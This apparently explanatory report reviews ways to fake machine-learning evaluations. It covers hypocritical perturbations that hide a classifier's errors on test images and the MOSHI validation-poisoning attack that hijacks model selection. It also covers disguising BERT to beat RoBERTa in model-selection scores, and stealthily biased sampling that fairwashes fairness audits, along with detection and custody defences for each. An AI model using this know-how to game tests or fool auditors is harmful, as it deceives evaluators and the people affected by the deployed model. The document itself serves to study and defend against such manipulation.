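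*With False Friends Like These, Who Can Have Self-Knowledge?* (Tao and Chen, 2020), the first draft of Tao and colleagues' paper, contains a toy example that helps explain the trade-off. Inputs lie on a line divided into stripes of width ε. In every other stripe all inputs are positive, and in the stripes between them only a quarter are. The most accurate classifier predicts "negative" in the mixed stripes and is wrong one time in eight. Each of its errors is within ε of a stripe where it predicts "positive", so an attacker can hide them all. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong three times in eight, but an attacker can't hide any of its errors, because changing the input never changes its prediction.

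Similarly, altered images raised the accuracy of an untrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet only to 12.6%, because the model gave most inputs the same label. Tao and Chen call this a trivial defence. A low hypocritical risk therefore means little unless the model is also accurate.

The defences can also fail if someone has tampered with the training data. On poisoned training images, THRM with λ = 5 produced a model with 15% clean accuracy, and an attacker could hide nearly all of its errors. TRADES reached 87% clean accuracy on the same data even with λ = 1. But *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* proves that, for a simple linear model trained on data with hypocritical alterations, adversarial training with the usual budget yields the same classifier as ordinary training.

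Robust models have improved since Tao and colleagues' experiments, in which the PGD-AT model kept 52% accuracy under attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models whose accuracy under attack ranged from 43.21% to 70.69%. On ImageNet, with half the attack budget, eleven robust classifiers listed in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) scored between 70% and 79% on clean images and between 39% and 54% under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks. None of these figures gives R_hyp(D⁻), the share of errors that an attacker could hide. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the public leaderboard RobustBench records each model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack, neither of which includes R_hyp(D⁻). Measuring it would require running the helpful attack on these newer models.

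### A network with a provable limit

An attack result shows only how many errors that particular attack can hide. When Tao and colleagues switched from projected gradient descent to C&W, another standard attack, the altered score of the THRM model with λ = 40 rose from 94.18% to 95.13%, which would turn a fail into a pass if the bar were 95%.

To get a real upper limit, they used a 2021 design called the ℓ∞-distance network. A unit in an ordinary network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so thousands of tiny changes can add up. A unit in this design takes the largest single difference between its inputs and its stored weights:

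u(x) = max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b, over all inputs i

If no input changes by more than ε, no difference changes by more than ε, and neither does the largest difference. The same holds in every later layer, so the model's final score for each label also changes by at most ε.

Suppose the network wrongly labels a cat as a dog. To hide the error, an attacker has to get the "cat" score above the "dog" score. The attack can raise the cat score and lower the dog score by at most ε each, so it can close the gap by at most 2ε (about 0.063 with the usual budget). If the gap is wider than that, no attack within the budget can hide the error. This check takes one run of the network per image.

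Tao and colleagues trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 that was only 56.66% accurate, too low for practical use. Their attack hid 47% of its errors, and they proved that no attack within the budget could hide more than 62.76% or raise the network's score on the test set above 83.86%. They write that nearly half of the errors are guaranteed to stay visible, but their certified figure supports only about 37%.

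### Who would build the defence in

All of these defences have to be in the model before the test starts, and a developer who plans to alter the test images has a strong incentive to leave them out. An honest team that downloads its test images has some reason to use the defences, if it can accept losing ten points of clean accuracy.

Such a developer could even train the model to benefit more from helpful alterations to its inputs. In *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, Frosio and Kautz (2023) trained a second network to alter images slightly so that later tampering, on the way to a classifier, would fail. They measured certified accuracy, the share of images that the classifier provably labels correctly under any change within the budget. With the classifier unchanged, alterations of up to 8/255 raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33% to 38%. When they trained the classifier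 and the altering network together, it rose from 29% to 41%. This is a real improvement if the altering network also runs in daily use, but a developer who runs it only on the test images is cheating.

A customer could write a limit on hypocritical risk into the contract. But measuring that risk takes labelled images that the developer hasn't touched, and anyone who has those images can measure the model's accuracy directly.

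So robust training mainly protects an honest developer from outsiders, who are badly placed to carry out this attack anyway, and does very little to stop a dishonest insider.

### Faking a robustness score

Some customers may set their bar on robust accuracy, the model's score when the tester attacks the images. Tao and Chen argued that a cheat cannot fake this figure if the cheat and the tester have the same budget. If the cheat moves an image x that the model gets wrong to a nearby x′ that it gets right, the tester's attack can move x′ back to x. They thought cheating might work if the tester had a smaller budget.

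Their argument covers only the images that the model gets wrong without an attack. The model gets many other images right until they are attacked, and a cheat can make those more resistant to attack. Moon, An and Song (2021), in *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, did this to protect photographs that people upload. Their method attacks an image repeatedly, averages the results, and shifts the image in the direction that makes those attacks less effective. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was 86.72% accurate on clean images and 51.68% accurate under AutoAttack. After they altered the images, the same model scored 81.70% under AutoAttack, with the defender and the attacker each allowed a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, with budgets of 4/255, the score rose from 27.52% to 47.14%.

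The answer to Tao and Chen's question is yes, and Zhou and colleagues' two-faced attack later produced a similar jump on purpose. Making such alterations has also become faster. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports protective alterations that take 0.02 to 0.26 seconds per image and help models that the method had no access to. At that rate, altering 10,000 test images would take between 3 and 43 minutes.

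When Frosio and Kautz altered images of handwritten digits for a classifier with no robust training, its certified accuracy stayed at zero.

Tao and Chen's argument implies that an evaluator who distrusts the test images can still treat true robust accuracy on them as a floor for clean accuracy on the originals, provided the tester's perturbation budget is at least as large as the cheat's. With that budget, the tester can turn any altered image back into its original, so every original the model misclassifies also counts against its robust accuracy. In Moon and colleagues' experiment, the faked robust accuracy of 81.70% was indeed below the model's real clean accuracy of 86.72%.

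Only a proof makes that floor certain, since an attack may fail to recover the original input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) makes the general point that a certificate with a large enough radius lets a user trust a prediction whether or not someone has altered the input. It adds that certificates usually require running the model many times, and proposes a guarantee that needs less computation but holds on average instead of for each input. But the floor is often very low. For the ℓ∞-distance network it was 33%, against a true accuracy of 57%, and for an ordinary network it is about zero.

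Certificates also depend on assumptions that a cheat can break. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) made smooth, natural-looking changes larger than the certified budget, and the altered images still received certificates. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a mistake in a published certifier that let anyone with access to the model's weights craft inputs that the software would certify as robust at any budget. *Position* (2025) warns that a certificate does not show that the predicted label is correct or that the input is unaltered. A tester with trustworthy labels can check the predictions but still has to guess how large a change the cheat might have made.

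### What an evaluator can check alone

An evaluator who took or commissioned the photographs should keep the original files to compare with the test set. Legitimate resizing and compression also change pixels, so it is better to compare the model's answers on the two sets than the images themselves. Such processing would probably turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, whereas a hypocritical attack only turns wrong answers right. With the ordinary ResNet-18, 562 of 10,000 answers would go from wrong to right and none from right to wrong.

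Recovering the original inputs after they have been altered is hard. Moon and colleagues tried to undo their own alterations with full knowledge of the method. When the method had started from a random point near each image, about 80% of the reconstructions ended up about as far from the original as the limit on alterations allowed.

If there are no originals, the evaluator can blur the images, compress them again, or print and re-photograph them. An alteration that depends on exact pixel values may not survive. But an attacker who expects this can simulate the blur or compression in each round of the attack and adjust the pixels until the alteration still works afterwards. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (2026) describes two methods that use this approach to protect photographs, one designed to withstand blurring and the other JPEG compression.

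Re-photographing isn't safe either. Frosio and Kautz changed the shapes of 62 printed characters and simulated scanning them with random rotation, perspective distortion, noise and blur. The classifier was unchanged, but its error rate fell from 3.85% to 3.08% and its certified error rate from 13.85% to 11.84%. These gains are small and the scanning was simulated, but the random processing did not cancel them. Frosio and Kautz also note that cleaning the input is less effective when the attacker has full access to the model.

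Another check is to run other models on the same images. Tao and Chen's draft tested transfer for plain accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and found that hypocritical examples transferred easily between ordinarily trained models but poorly from those to models with robust training. An evaluator could keep a few ordinarily trained models whose accuracy on honest images is well known. If a model that usually scores 90% scores 97% on the supplied images, either the images are unusually easy or someone has altered them. A careful attacker would try not to raise these models' scores, and Tao and Chen point out that someone who wants to help one model has no wish to help its competitors. They left the design of an attack that helps only the chosen model to later work.

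Adding a little random noise to each image and looking for changed answers requires no access to the weights, but it would detect only alterations that had barely worked. In the simplified model of 3,072 pixel values used earlier, a coordinated change of 8/255 per value moved the total by about 96w. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and move it by only about 1.7w. An evaluator with the weights can use a directed attack instead, but that changes an ordinary model's answer on nearly every image, whether or not the image had been altered.

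Collecting fresh images is the most reliable check, and it can take as few as 100 images. Suppose a model scores 99.9% on the supplied test set. After the developer hands over the final model, the evaluator photographs and labels 100 new examples of the same kind, and rejects the model if it gets two or more wrong. A model that is really 94.4% accurate would fail this check about 98% of the time, while a true 99.9% model would fail about once in 200 tries. The attacker has never had these images, so they can't have been altered. The check is much weaker against a model that falls just short of the claimed accuracy. A model that is really 99.5% accurate would fail only 9% of the time, and catching it reliably would take thousands of new images, each with a trustworthy label.

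## Corrupted validation data that make a team choose the wrong model

A team that needs a classifier usually trains dozens or hundreds of candidates with different hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers. It then compares the candidates on a validation set of held-out data and keeps the one with the lowest average loss. Only that model goes on to the final test. Someone who corrupts the validation set can therefore influence which model the team deploys without altering any model or the test.

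### How a few samples reverse a ranking

Suppose a team has three candidates and 1,000 honest validation samples, and an attacker adds 50 more.

| Candidate | Time per prediction | Accuracy, honest samples | Loss, honest samples | Loss, 50 added samples | Loss, all 1,050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 ms | 95% | 0.20 | 6.0 | 0.476 |
| B | 4 ms | 94% | 0.25 | 5.5 | 0.500 |
| C | 10 ms | 89% | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.405 |

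The selection code now picks C, the slowest and least accurate of the three. The models are honest and so is the code.

This works because cross-entropy loss has no upper limit. A loss of 6.0 means that A gave the recorded label a probability of 0.25%, and one such sample adds as much to the total loss as 30 ordinary ones. If A's average loss is lower than C's by d on n clean samples and higher by D on m added ones, the ranking flips when m × D > n × d. Here d is 0.20 and D is 5.5, so 37 added samples are enough.

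Choosing by accuracy would be safer, since each sample can add at most one error. Even if A got all 50 added samples wrong and C got them all right, A would still have the higher accuracy, 90.5% to 89.5%.

Some rankings are this fragile even without an attacker. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, found that removing two human votes from Chatbot Arena, 0.003% of the total, changed the top-ranked model. Ordinary labelling mistakes can also favour the wrong candidate. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports what happened when correctly labelled ImageNet images were removed. Once the share of mislabelled images had risen from 2.9% to about 9%, the small ResNet-18 was more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels, but the original labels still favoured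 ResNet-50.

### The MOSHI attack

Petrucci, Pajola and colleagues built a generator for corrupted validation samples in *Moshi Moshi?* (2025) and named the attack MOSHI, short for model selection hijacking. An earlier version, in Petrucci's *Model Selection Hijacking Attack* (2023), targeted only energy use and had a success rate of up to 98.6%.

The attacker can read and change the validation set. They can also read the training data, but they can't change it, and they have no control over the candidates, the loss function or the selection code. They choose a "hijack metric", a quantity that they want the winning model to have as much of as possible. Petrucci and colleagues tried three goals:

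- Poor generalization, measured as the model's loss on the original validation set.
- High latency, measured as the time the model takes to process a set of inputs.
- High energy use, estimated in two ways. One was a simulator of specialised AI chips. The other was a count of the neurons with non-zero output, because these chips save energy by skipping zeros.

A cloud provider could have a motive for the last two, since a customer who picks a model that uses more power pays more. An outsider could upload a public dataset already split into training, validation and test sets, as many datasets on Kaggle and Hugging Face are.

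The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an input into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the code. A variational autoencoder also keeps the codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so the decoder can turn random noise into new samples. A conditional one also receives the label, so it can produce an image for the label "7", for example.

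Petrucci and colleagues first give each candidate c a weight based on its hijack metric m:

α(c) = (highest m − m(c)) / (highest m − lowest m)

If the attacker in the toy example wants high latency, A gets a weight of 1, B gets 0.75 and C gets 0. Each training step then goes like this:

1. Encode and decode a real sample, and measure how far the copy is from the original (L_rec) and how far the code strays from the bell-shaped distribution (L_KL).
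2. Decode random noise into new samples.
3. Run every candidate on the new samples, multiply each candidate's loss by its weight, and average the results. This is the hijack cost, H.
4. Adjust the autoencoder to reduce (L_rec + L_KL − H)².

A high H means the new samples hurt A and B. C has a weight of zero, so its losses don't count towards H, and C wins if the samples hurt it less than they hurt A and B.

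The squared expression in step 4 is smallest when H equals the other two terms combined, so a generator that does a lot of damage also makes poor copies. Petrucci and colleagues found that the copying error and the hijack cost followed the same trend during training, and the finished samples looked little or nothing like real digits, photographs or recordings.

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the trained candidates. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows which designs the team will try but lacks the trained models, so they train substitutes and rely on the attack transferring to the real candidates. In the 2025 version of *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack*, by Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues, the black-box attacker also reads the training data. The version presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026 overstates the case by describing the attack as needing no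 access to training data, model internals or system configuration, since even the black-box attacker must know the list of designs.

### What the attack achieved

Petrucci and colleagues ran the attack on three tasks. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they trained 180 simple networks with different depths, widths and learning rates. For CIFAR-10, they trained 42 DenseNets, a type of image classifier. Speech Commands, which contains one-second recordings of 35 spoken commands, had 16 candidates. They also split the models for each task into smaller groups, for example by learning rate, and attacked each group separately.

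The reported average success rate is 75.42%. An attack counts as a success if the chosen model has a higher hijack metric than the model the team would have chosen without the attack, however small the difference. The average gives equal weight to 66 combinations of task, goal, grouping and attacker knowledge, although some contain 18 attacks and others only one.

The average across combinations was about 95% for MNIST, 77% for CIFAR-10 and 47% for Speech Commands. The generalization attack failed in only one group, while the latency attack averaged about 62%. White-box attackers, who knew the trained models, averaged 75.1%, nearly the same as the 75.8% for black-box attackers.

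The size of the damage varied much more. The next table shows the ratio of the hijacked choice's result to the honest one's when the attacker replaced the whole validation set and the team chose from the full grid. A value of 2 means twice as much, and a value below 1 means the attack backfired. Each pair lists the white-box result first.

| Attacker's goal | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Speech Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
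| Higher loss on clean data | 21.27 / 21.27 | 1.12 / 1.18 | 4.14 / 2.32 |
| Higher latency | 3.82 / 3.82 | 0.77 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| More energy, by simulator | 1.24 / 1.24 | 1.01 / 1.01 | n/a |
| More active neurons | 6.29 / 6.29 | 1.03 / 1.03 | 0.63 / 0.81 |

The paper's headline figures are averages of these ratios. The "88.30% decrease in generalization capabilities" is 1 − 1/8.55, where 8.55 is the average of the six ratios in the first row. It means that the loss on clean data was on average about eight and a half times as high, not that accuracy fell by 88.30%. The 83.33% increase in latency is the second row's average minus one, and it comes entirely from MNIST. On the other two tasks, the latency attack led to a model that was about as fast as the honest choice or 20% to 23% faster.

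The energy figures have the same problem. The simulator gives an average increase of 12.65%, but on CIFAR-10 the increase was only about 1%. Counting active neurons gives an average increase of 167.98%, which is again high because of MNIST. The 105.85% in the abstract pools both measures. The simulator didn't support the speech models, on which the attack reduced the number of active neurons. Petrucci and colleagues suspect that their autoencoder is badly suited to audio.

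The MNIST result may arise because a validation set full of meaningless images favours a network that has learned nothing. If such a network gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, its loss is 2.30 on any image. A trained network can be confidently wrong about a meaningless image, which gives it a far higher loss. The numbers fit this explanation, because 2.30 is 21 times 0.11, a plausible loss for a small working digit classifier. If this is right, plain noise with arbitrary labels might work about as well as the autoencoder, but Petrucci and colleagues don't report that comparison.

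The attack can only promote a model that the team has already trained, so the worst it can do is make the team choose the worst candidate. If the team drops failed training runs and very slow designs before the comparison, the attacker has far fewer bad candidates to promote.

Attackers don't have to replace the whole validation set either. Petrucci and colleagues replaced between 10% and 100% of it and, as the toy example would suggest, saw no clear advantage in replacing everything. On Speech Commands, the results were erratic at every replacement level.

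### An earlier attack on choosing pre-trained models

MOSHI's inventors call it the first attack on model selection. It may be the first to work by corrupting the validation set, but Zhu, Qin and colleagues had already attacked a different way of choosing models in *Pass off Fish Eyes for Pearls* (2022). Teams often fine-tune a pre-trained model by training it further on their own task. Fine-tuning every available model takes a lot of computation, so some teams choose one by running their data through each untuned model and scoring how closely its internal representations match the labels.

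Zhu and colleagues disguised BERT, an older language model, so that it would beat the better RoBERTa on this score, by training it to give similar representations to texts with the same label. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, BERT's score rose from −0.35 to 1.05, against −0.32 for RoBERTa. After fine-tuning, the disguised BERT was still less accurate than RoBERTa, at 92.8% against 94.5%. On the three tasks where they tried small samples, 50 examples per class and about a minute on one graphics card were enough to raise BERT's score above RoBERTa's.

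Zhu and colleagues also selected a subset of the data that favored BERT, without changing either model. On 957 chosen SST-2 examples, BERT scored 1.78 and RoBERTa 0.02. They considered this hard in practice because the attacker would have to control the evaluation data. MOSHI assumes the attacker has that access.

Brief fine-tuning revealed the performance difference that the manipulation had hidden. RoBERTa was ahead on SST-2 within half a pass through the training data. After one pass, it led by 87.2% to 83.4% on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing.

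### What the final test catches

An untouched test set reveals a manipulated model choice if the chosen model's accuracy falls below the quality bar. Candidate C, with 89% accuracy, would fail a 93% bar, but if the bar were 85%, it would pass and the team would never learn that it had rejected a better model.

An accuracy test doesn't measure latency or energy use, so it can miss a slow or power-hungry model. Pajola and colleagues report that their latency and energy attacks had a negligible effect on classification performance. But Petrucci and colleagues seem to say that on MNIST the attacks with different goals all led to the same model. If so, the model that was 3.8 times slower also had 21 times the loss, and an accuracy test would have caught it. In either case, the remedy is to include latency and energy in the quality bar and measure them on the hardware the team will use.

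Comparing the winner's validation and test results does little to reveal the corruption. In the toy example, C's loss is 0.405 on the corrupted validation set and 0.40 on clean data, which looks normal. The warning sign is in the rejected candidates, where A's loss is 0.476 on the corrupted set and 0.20 on clean data. A team would see this gap only if it also ran the rejected candidates on clean data. If it then switched to A, it would have used the test set to choose a model and would need fresh data for the final judgement.

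Even a large disagreement between two datasets about which model is best doesn't prove tampering. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared 96 model configurations on recorded interviews. The configuration that ranked first in cross-validation, which rotates the validation role through different parts of the data, ranked 20th on the official test set, and the one that ranked first on the test set ranked 41st in cross-validation. Nobody had tampered with the data, but the test set was small and differed somewhat from the training data.

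### Separate custody and random splits

A team can make the attack harder by getting its validation and test data from different sources and putting different people in charge of them. An attacker then has to corrupt both sets to get a bad model chosen and approved. The ready-made splits of a single public dataset don't provide this protection, because whoever uploaded the dataset could have added hypocritical examples to both the validation and test sets.

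Recording a digital fingerprint of the validation file before training would expose later changes. This stops a white-box attacker, who needs the trained candidate models to corrupt the file. But a black-box attacker can corrupt it before the fingerprint is recorded, and was just as successful in the experiments.

The evidence for separate custody is indirect. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) studied the reverse case, in which the training data were corrupted and the validation data came from a trusted source. Choosing hyperparameters on the trusted set reduced the damage in some cases, especially for regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. No one seems to have published a test of separate custody against MOSHI.

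The team could also pool the training and validation data and draw new random splits many times. Suppose the team in the toy example also has 4,000 training samples. After pooling, the 50 bad samples make up 1% of each validation split on average, down from 4.8%, and the team chooses A again. But if the attacker has replaced all 1,000 validation samples, a fifth of every split is bad, far more than is needed to make the team choose C. Pooling also puts bad samples in the training data. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* makes the same objection to cross-validation, where every split would contain poisoned points. Pajola and colleagues tested MOSHI only on a fixed split and left cross-validation to future work.

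Random splits help when a split is merely unlucky. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, retested nine programs that label words by part of speech, each of which had been reported as the best on the same standard split. Some of the rankings did not reliably hold on random splits.

Retraining on the same split is a poor substitute for drawing fresh splits. In a simulation in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), 20 training runs on one frozen split made the evaluation of a method called RandomFeatures as precise as using a test set 2.3 times as large, while 20 fresh splits were equivalent to a test set 9.3 times as large. For two other methods, repeated runs on the frozen split did not improve precision.

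In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020), Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues replied to Gorman and Bedrick that random splits also make models look better than they are. Even splits designed to be as hard as possible often understated the errors on new data.

### Looking for samples that don't belong

MOSHI's samples are easy to recognise, so someone should look at the validation images. If an attacker has replaced 10% of them, a reviewer who opens 50 at random has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one fake.

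Software can do a similar check on data that people can't easily inspect. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to detect that two sets of images come from different sources. The best method ran a trained classifier on both sets and compared the probabilities it gave to each label. With 10,000 samples, this method detected 66% of changes when they affected a tenth of the images and 86% when they affected all of them. It detected 92% of large changes from 500 samples. It also flagged the original MNIST split, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, so an alarm doesn't always mean that something is wrong.

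Rabanser and colleagues did not intend their method as a defence against attackers. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2022) later showed that an attacker with full knowledge of such statistical tests could make them much less likely to detect a difference. Petrucci and colleagues suggest MagNet, a filter that rejects inputs unlike normal data. But Carlini and Wagner had already defeated it in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), using inputs made to fool their own copy of the filter.

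Petrucci and colleagues expect future attacks to produce more realistic samples, which would get past both a reviewer and a filter. A team can still look for the samples that decided the result. For votes, Huang and colleagues' method identifies the few that flip a ranking so that people can examine them. For a validation set, the team can sort the samples by how much worse the runner-up did than the winner on each one. In the toy example, the 50 added samples would be at or near the top of the list. An attacker could hide them by making each gap smaller, but would then need more samples. With a gap of 0.5 instead of 5.5, reversing the order of A and C would take more than 400 samples instead of 37.

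## Fairness audits run on a sample the audited company chose

A company that picks the records for its own audit can make its model look better than it is, even if every record is genuine. Researchers have studied this mostly in fairness audits, where the quality bar limits how differently a model may treat two groups of people. They use the term "fairwashing" for making an unfair system appear to meet such a bar.

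### The disparate impact ratio

Suppose a model approves or refuses loans, with an approval rate of p₀ in one group and p₁ in the other. Its disparate impact ratio is

DI = min(p₀, p₁) / max(p₀, p₁)

Equal rates give a ratio of 1, and auditors often require at least 0.8.

The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies issued in 1978 to judge hiring tests. If one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's, agencies generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a procedure with an adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer can justify it.

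The Guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The National Law Review reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind its part of the Guidelines from January 2027. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that former agency leaders dispute the Justice Department's opinion. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that employers will still be liable for disparate impact without the Guidelines. Rescinding them would not change how the manipulation works, because it works the same way with any threshold the auditor uses.

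### What 28 records can do

Suppose the model approves 30% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 0.6. A typical random sample of 500 people from each group contains 150 approvals in A and 250 in B. Before handing it over, the company swaps 28 refused members of A for approved ones from its files, and 28 approved members of B for refused ones. The sample now has 178 and 222 approvals, a ratio of 0.80. Every record is real and the model made every decision, so an auditor who has only the sample will pass the model.

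Someone who knows the true rates could catch this. The number of approvals in a random sample of 500 has a standard error of √(500 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 10.2, in group A and 11.2 in group B. The swaps therefore moved the counts by 2.7 and 2.5 standard errors. Only about one random sample in 1,000 would differ that much from the true rates across both groups combined.

With 100 people per group, the same shift of 5.6 percentage points is only 1.2 standard errors for one group and 1.1 for the other. About a quarter of honest samples differ by at least that much, so a test gives no reason to suspect the sample.

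With samples that small, the company can pass without selecting individual records. About one random sample in 20 would reach 0.8 by luck, so the company can keep drawing random samples and submit the first one that passes. With 500 people per group, fewer than one in 5,000 would reach 0.8.

### Stealthily biased sampling

Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, asked whether anyone could detect such a choice without the company's full data. In their scenario, a company publishes part of its dataset, including its decisions, as proof of fairness. The detector has some independent records from the same population, such as people's incomes, but doesn't know what the company decided about those people.

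The crude way to cheat is case-control sampling. The company sorts its records into four bins (A approved, A refused, B approved, B refused) and draws however many it needs from each bin at random. Approved people tend to have higher incomes than refused people, so adding approved members of group A can leave a trace by making the group look richer than it is.

Stealthily biased sampling uses the same four bins but is careful about which records it takes from them:

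1. Choose one approval rate α for both groups, and work out how many records each bin must supply.
2. Give each record i a chance μᵢ of selection, so that the chances in each bin add up to the number needed.
3. Among all the sets of chances that do this, find the one whose Wasserstein distance from honest sampling is smallest. Honest sampling gives every one of N records the same chance, K/N, where K is the sample size.
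4. Draw the sample using those chances.

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. If each record is a pile of sand placed according to the person's features, the work is the amount of sand moved times the distance it travels. Moving weight from a refused applicant to an approved one with nearly the same income and age takes little work, so the method favours such swaps.

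Step 3 is the same mathematical problem as shipping goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest cost. Computing time grows roughly as N to the power 2.5, which made the method impractical above about 10,000 records. *Fast Stealthily Biased Sampling Using Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (Yamamoto and Hara, 2024) made it about ten times faster on large datasets without making the doctored samples any worse.

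### How undetectable it is

Fukuchi and colleagues support their claim that the fraud is hard to detect with a guessing game borrowed from cryptography. A coin toss decides whether the detector receives an honest sample or a doctored one, and the detector guesses which it is. The detector's advantage is

Adv = |P(correct guess) − 1/2|

which is zero for someone who guesses at random. They allow the detector to know the true distribution of the features exactly and to use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Under a condition that the data are not too concentrated at any one value, they prove that

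Adv ≤ (K/C)^(1/s) · W + a term that vanishes as K grows

in the simplest case, s = 1. Here W is the Wasserstein distance between honest and doctored samples, and C and s describe how spread out the data are. Stealthily biased sampling makes W as small as it can, which also minimises this limit on the detector's advantage. Real detectors know less than this one, so Fukuchi and colleagues conclude that they would do even worse.

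The conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. The limit rises with the sample size, and if the company has to change its approval rates a lot, even the smallest possible W may be too large for the limit to be useful. The theorem also covers only one test, applied to people's features. A detector who knows all the company's decisions can compare approval rates directly, and choosing lookalikes does not hide a change in those rates.

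The loan experiment used 1,000 simulated applicants with incomes spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender approved one group above an income of 0.5 and the other above 0.3, so the approval rates were 50% and 70%. It then published 200 records, and the detector compared the incomes in them with those of 200 other people. Over 100 repetitions, both crude and stealthy biased sampling cut the approval gap in the published records from 20 points to below 10. When the lender aimed for 60% approval in both groups, the detector's tests flagged the stealthy samples about 5% of the time, the same rate as for honest samples. The tests flagged the crude samples more often when they compared incomes within each group.

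Much of this success comes from the small samples. With about 100 people per group on each side, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flags a gap only when it reaches about 0.19, and the lender had to shift each group by only 0.10.

A lender whose decisions are partly random can manipulate the sample undetected even more easily. Fukuchi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a lender for whom income only raised the chance of approval. That lender could aim for almost any approval rate between 25% and 95% without detection. Applicants with the same income now had different outcomes, so the lender could change the mix of outcomes in the sample while barely changing the incomes.

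The researchers also used real data from COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that it tended to give Black defendants higher scores than white ones. From 4,000 defendants' records, the researchers chose 2,000 that made the scores look much more even. The chosen records' Wasserstein distance from 1,278 held-out records was no larger than an honest sample's. ProPublica could find the bias because Florida's open-records laws made the entire dataset public.

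### Reweighting and moving records

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit with three parties. The auditee holds the model and the full dataset, and hands over a sample. The auditor calculates the fairness ratio from that sample alone. A supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator or a court-appointed expert, can demand the full dataset and check whether the sample represents it. The auditee is liable if the model is unfair or if the sample doesn't allow a proper assessment.

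The auditee therefore wants a distribution that meets the 0.8 bar and is otherwise as close as possible to the real one. Closeness depends on the measure of distance, and Lafargue and colleagues tried two.

With the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the answer is to reweight the records. This is the entropic projection. Each record gets a weight of exp(ξ · Φ)/Z, where Φ records the person's group and decision, Z keeps the average weight at 1, and the software adjusts the numbers in ξ until the ratio hits its target. Everybody in the same bin gets the same weight. For the example with 500 people per group, the weights are:

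| Group and decision | Honest count | Doctored count | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 150 | 178 | 1.19 |
| A, refused | 350 | 322 | 0.92 |
| B, approved | 250 | 222 | 0.89 |
| B, refused | 250 | 278 | 1.11 |

The audited company then draws records at random, with an approved member of group A 19% more likely to be picked than in an honest draw. This is case-control sampling that stops once the ratio reaches the bar, whereas Fukuchi and colleagues aimed for equal approval rates.

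With the Wasserstein distance, the auditee can also change the contents of records. One family of methods gradually adjusts a person's features until the model's decision changes. This can produce impossible values, such as an age of −1, so a variant replaces each value with the nearest one that occurs in the data. Another method edits only the group or the decision and leaves the features as they are. Both fabricate evidence, which an authority with the full dataset could expose by looking up the records.

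The matching method uses only real people's records. At each step it replaces one record with a copy of another, choosing the replacement that raises the ratio most per unit of distance moved. Lafargue and colleagues found that it gave the best overall compromise between a fair-looking ratio and a realistic sample. For 20,000 records, matching took three to ten minutes and reweighting took less than one.

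### Four ways to check a sample

The authority compares the submitted sample with the full data. Lafargue and colleagues used four kinds of test:

- KL divergence adds up q · log(q/p) over all types of record, where q is a type's share of the sample and p its share of the full data. It is infinite if the sample contains a record that doesn't exist in the full data.
- The Wasserstein distance is the measure that stealthily biased sampling minimises, taken here between the sample and the full data.
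- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the model's decisions within each group. When there are only two possible decisions, the gap it measures is just the difference in approval rates.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar records are to each other within the sample, within the full data, and between the two.

They ran most of these both on complete records and on group and decision alone, for seven tests in all. To set the threshold for a distance, the authority draws many honest samples of the same size as the submitted one and measures how far each is from the full data. It flags the submitted sample if it is further from the full data than 95% of the honest samples.

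The worked example shows why sample size matters. The KL divergence between the doctored and honest counts is 0.0068, however many people are sampled. For a simple check on the two approval rates, the test statistic is about twice the divergence times the number of records, and the 95% cut-off is 5.99. A doctored sample of 1,000 people therefore scores 13.5 and fails, while one of 200 scores 2.7 and passes.

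### How far the ratio could go

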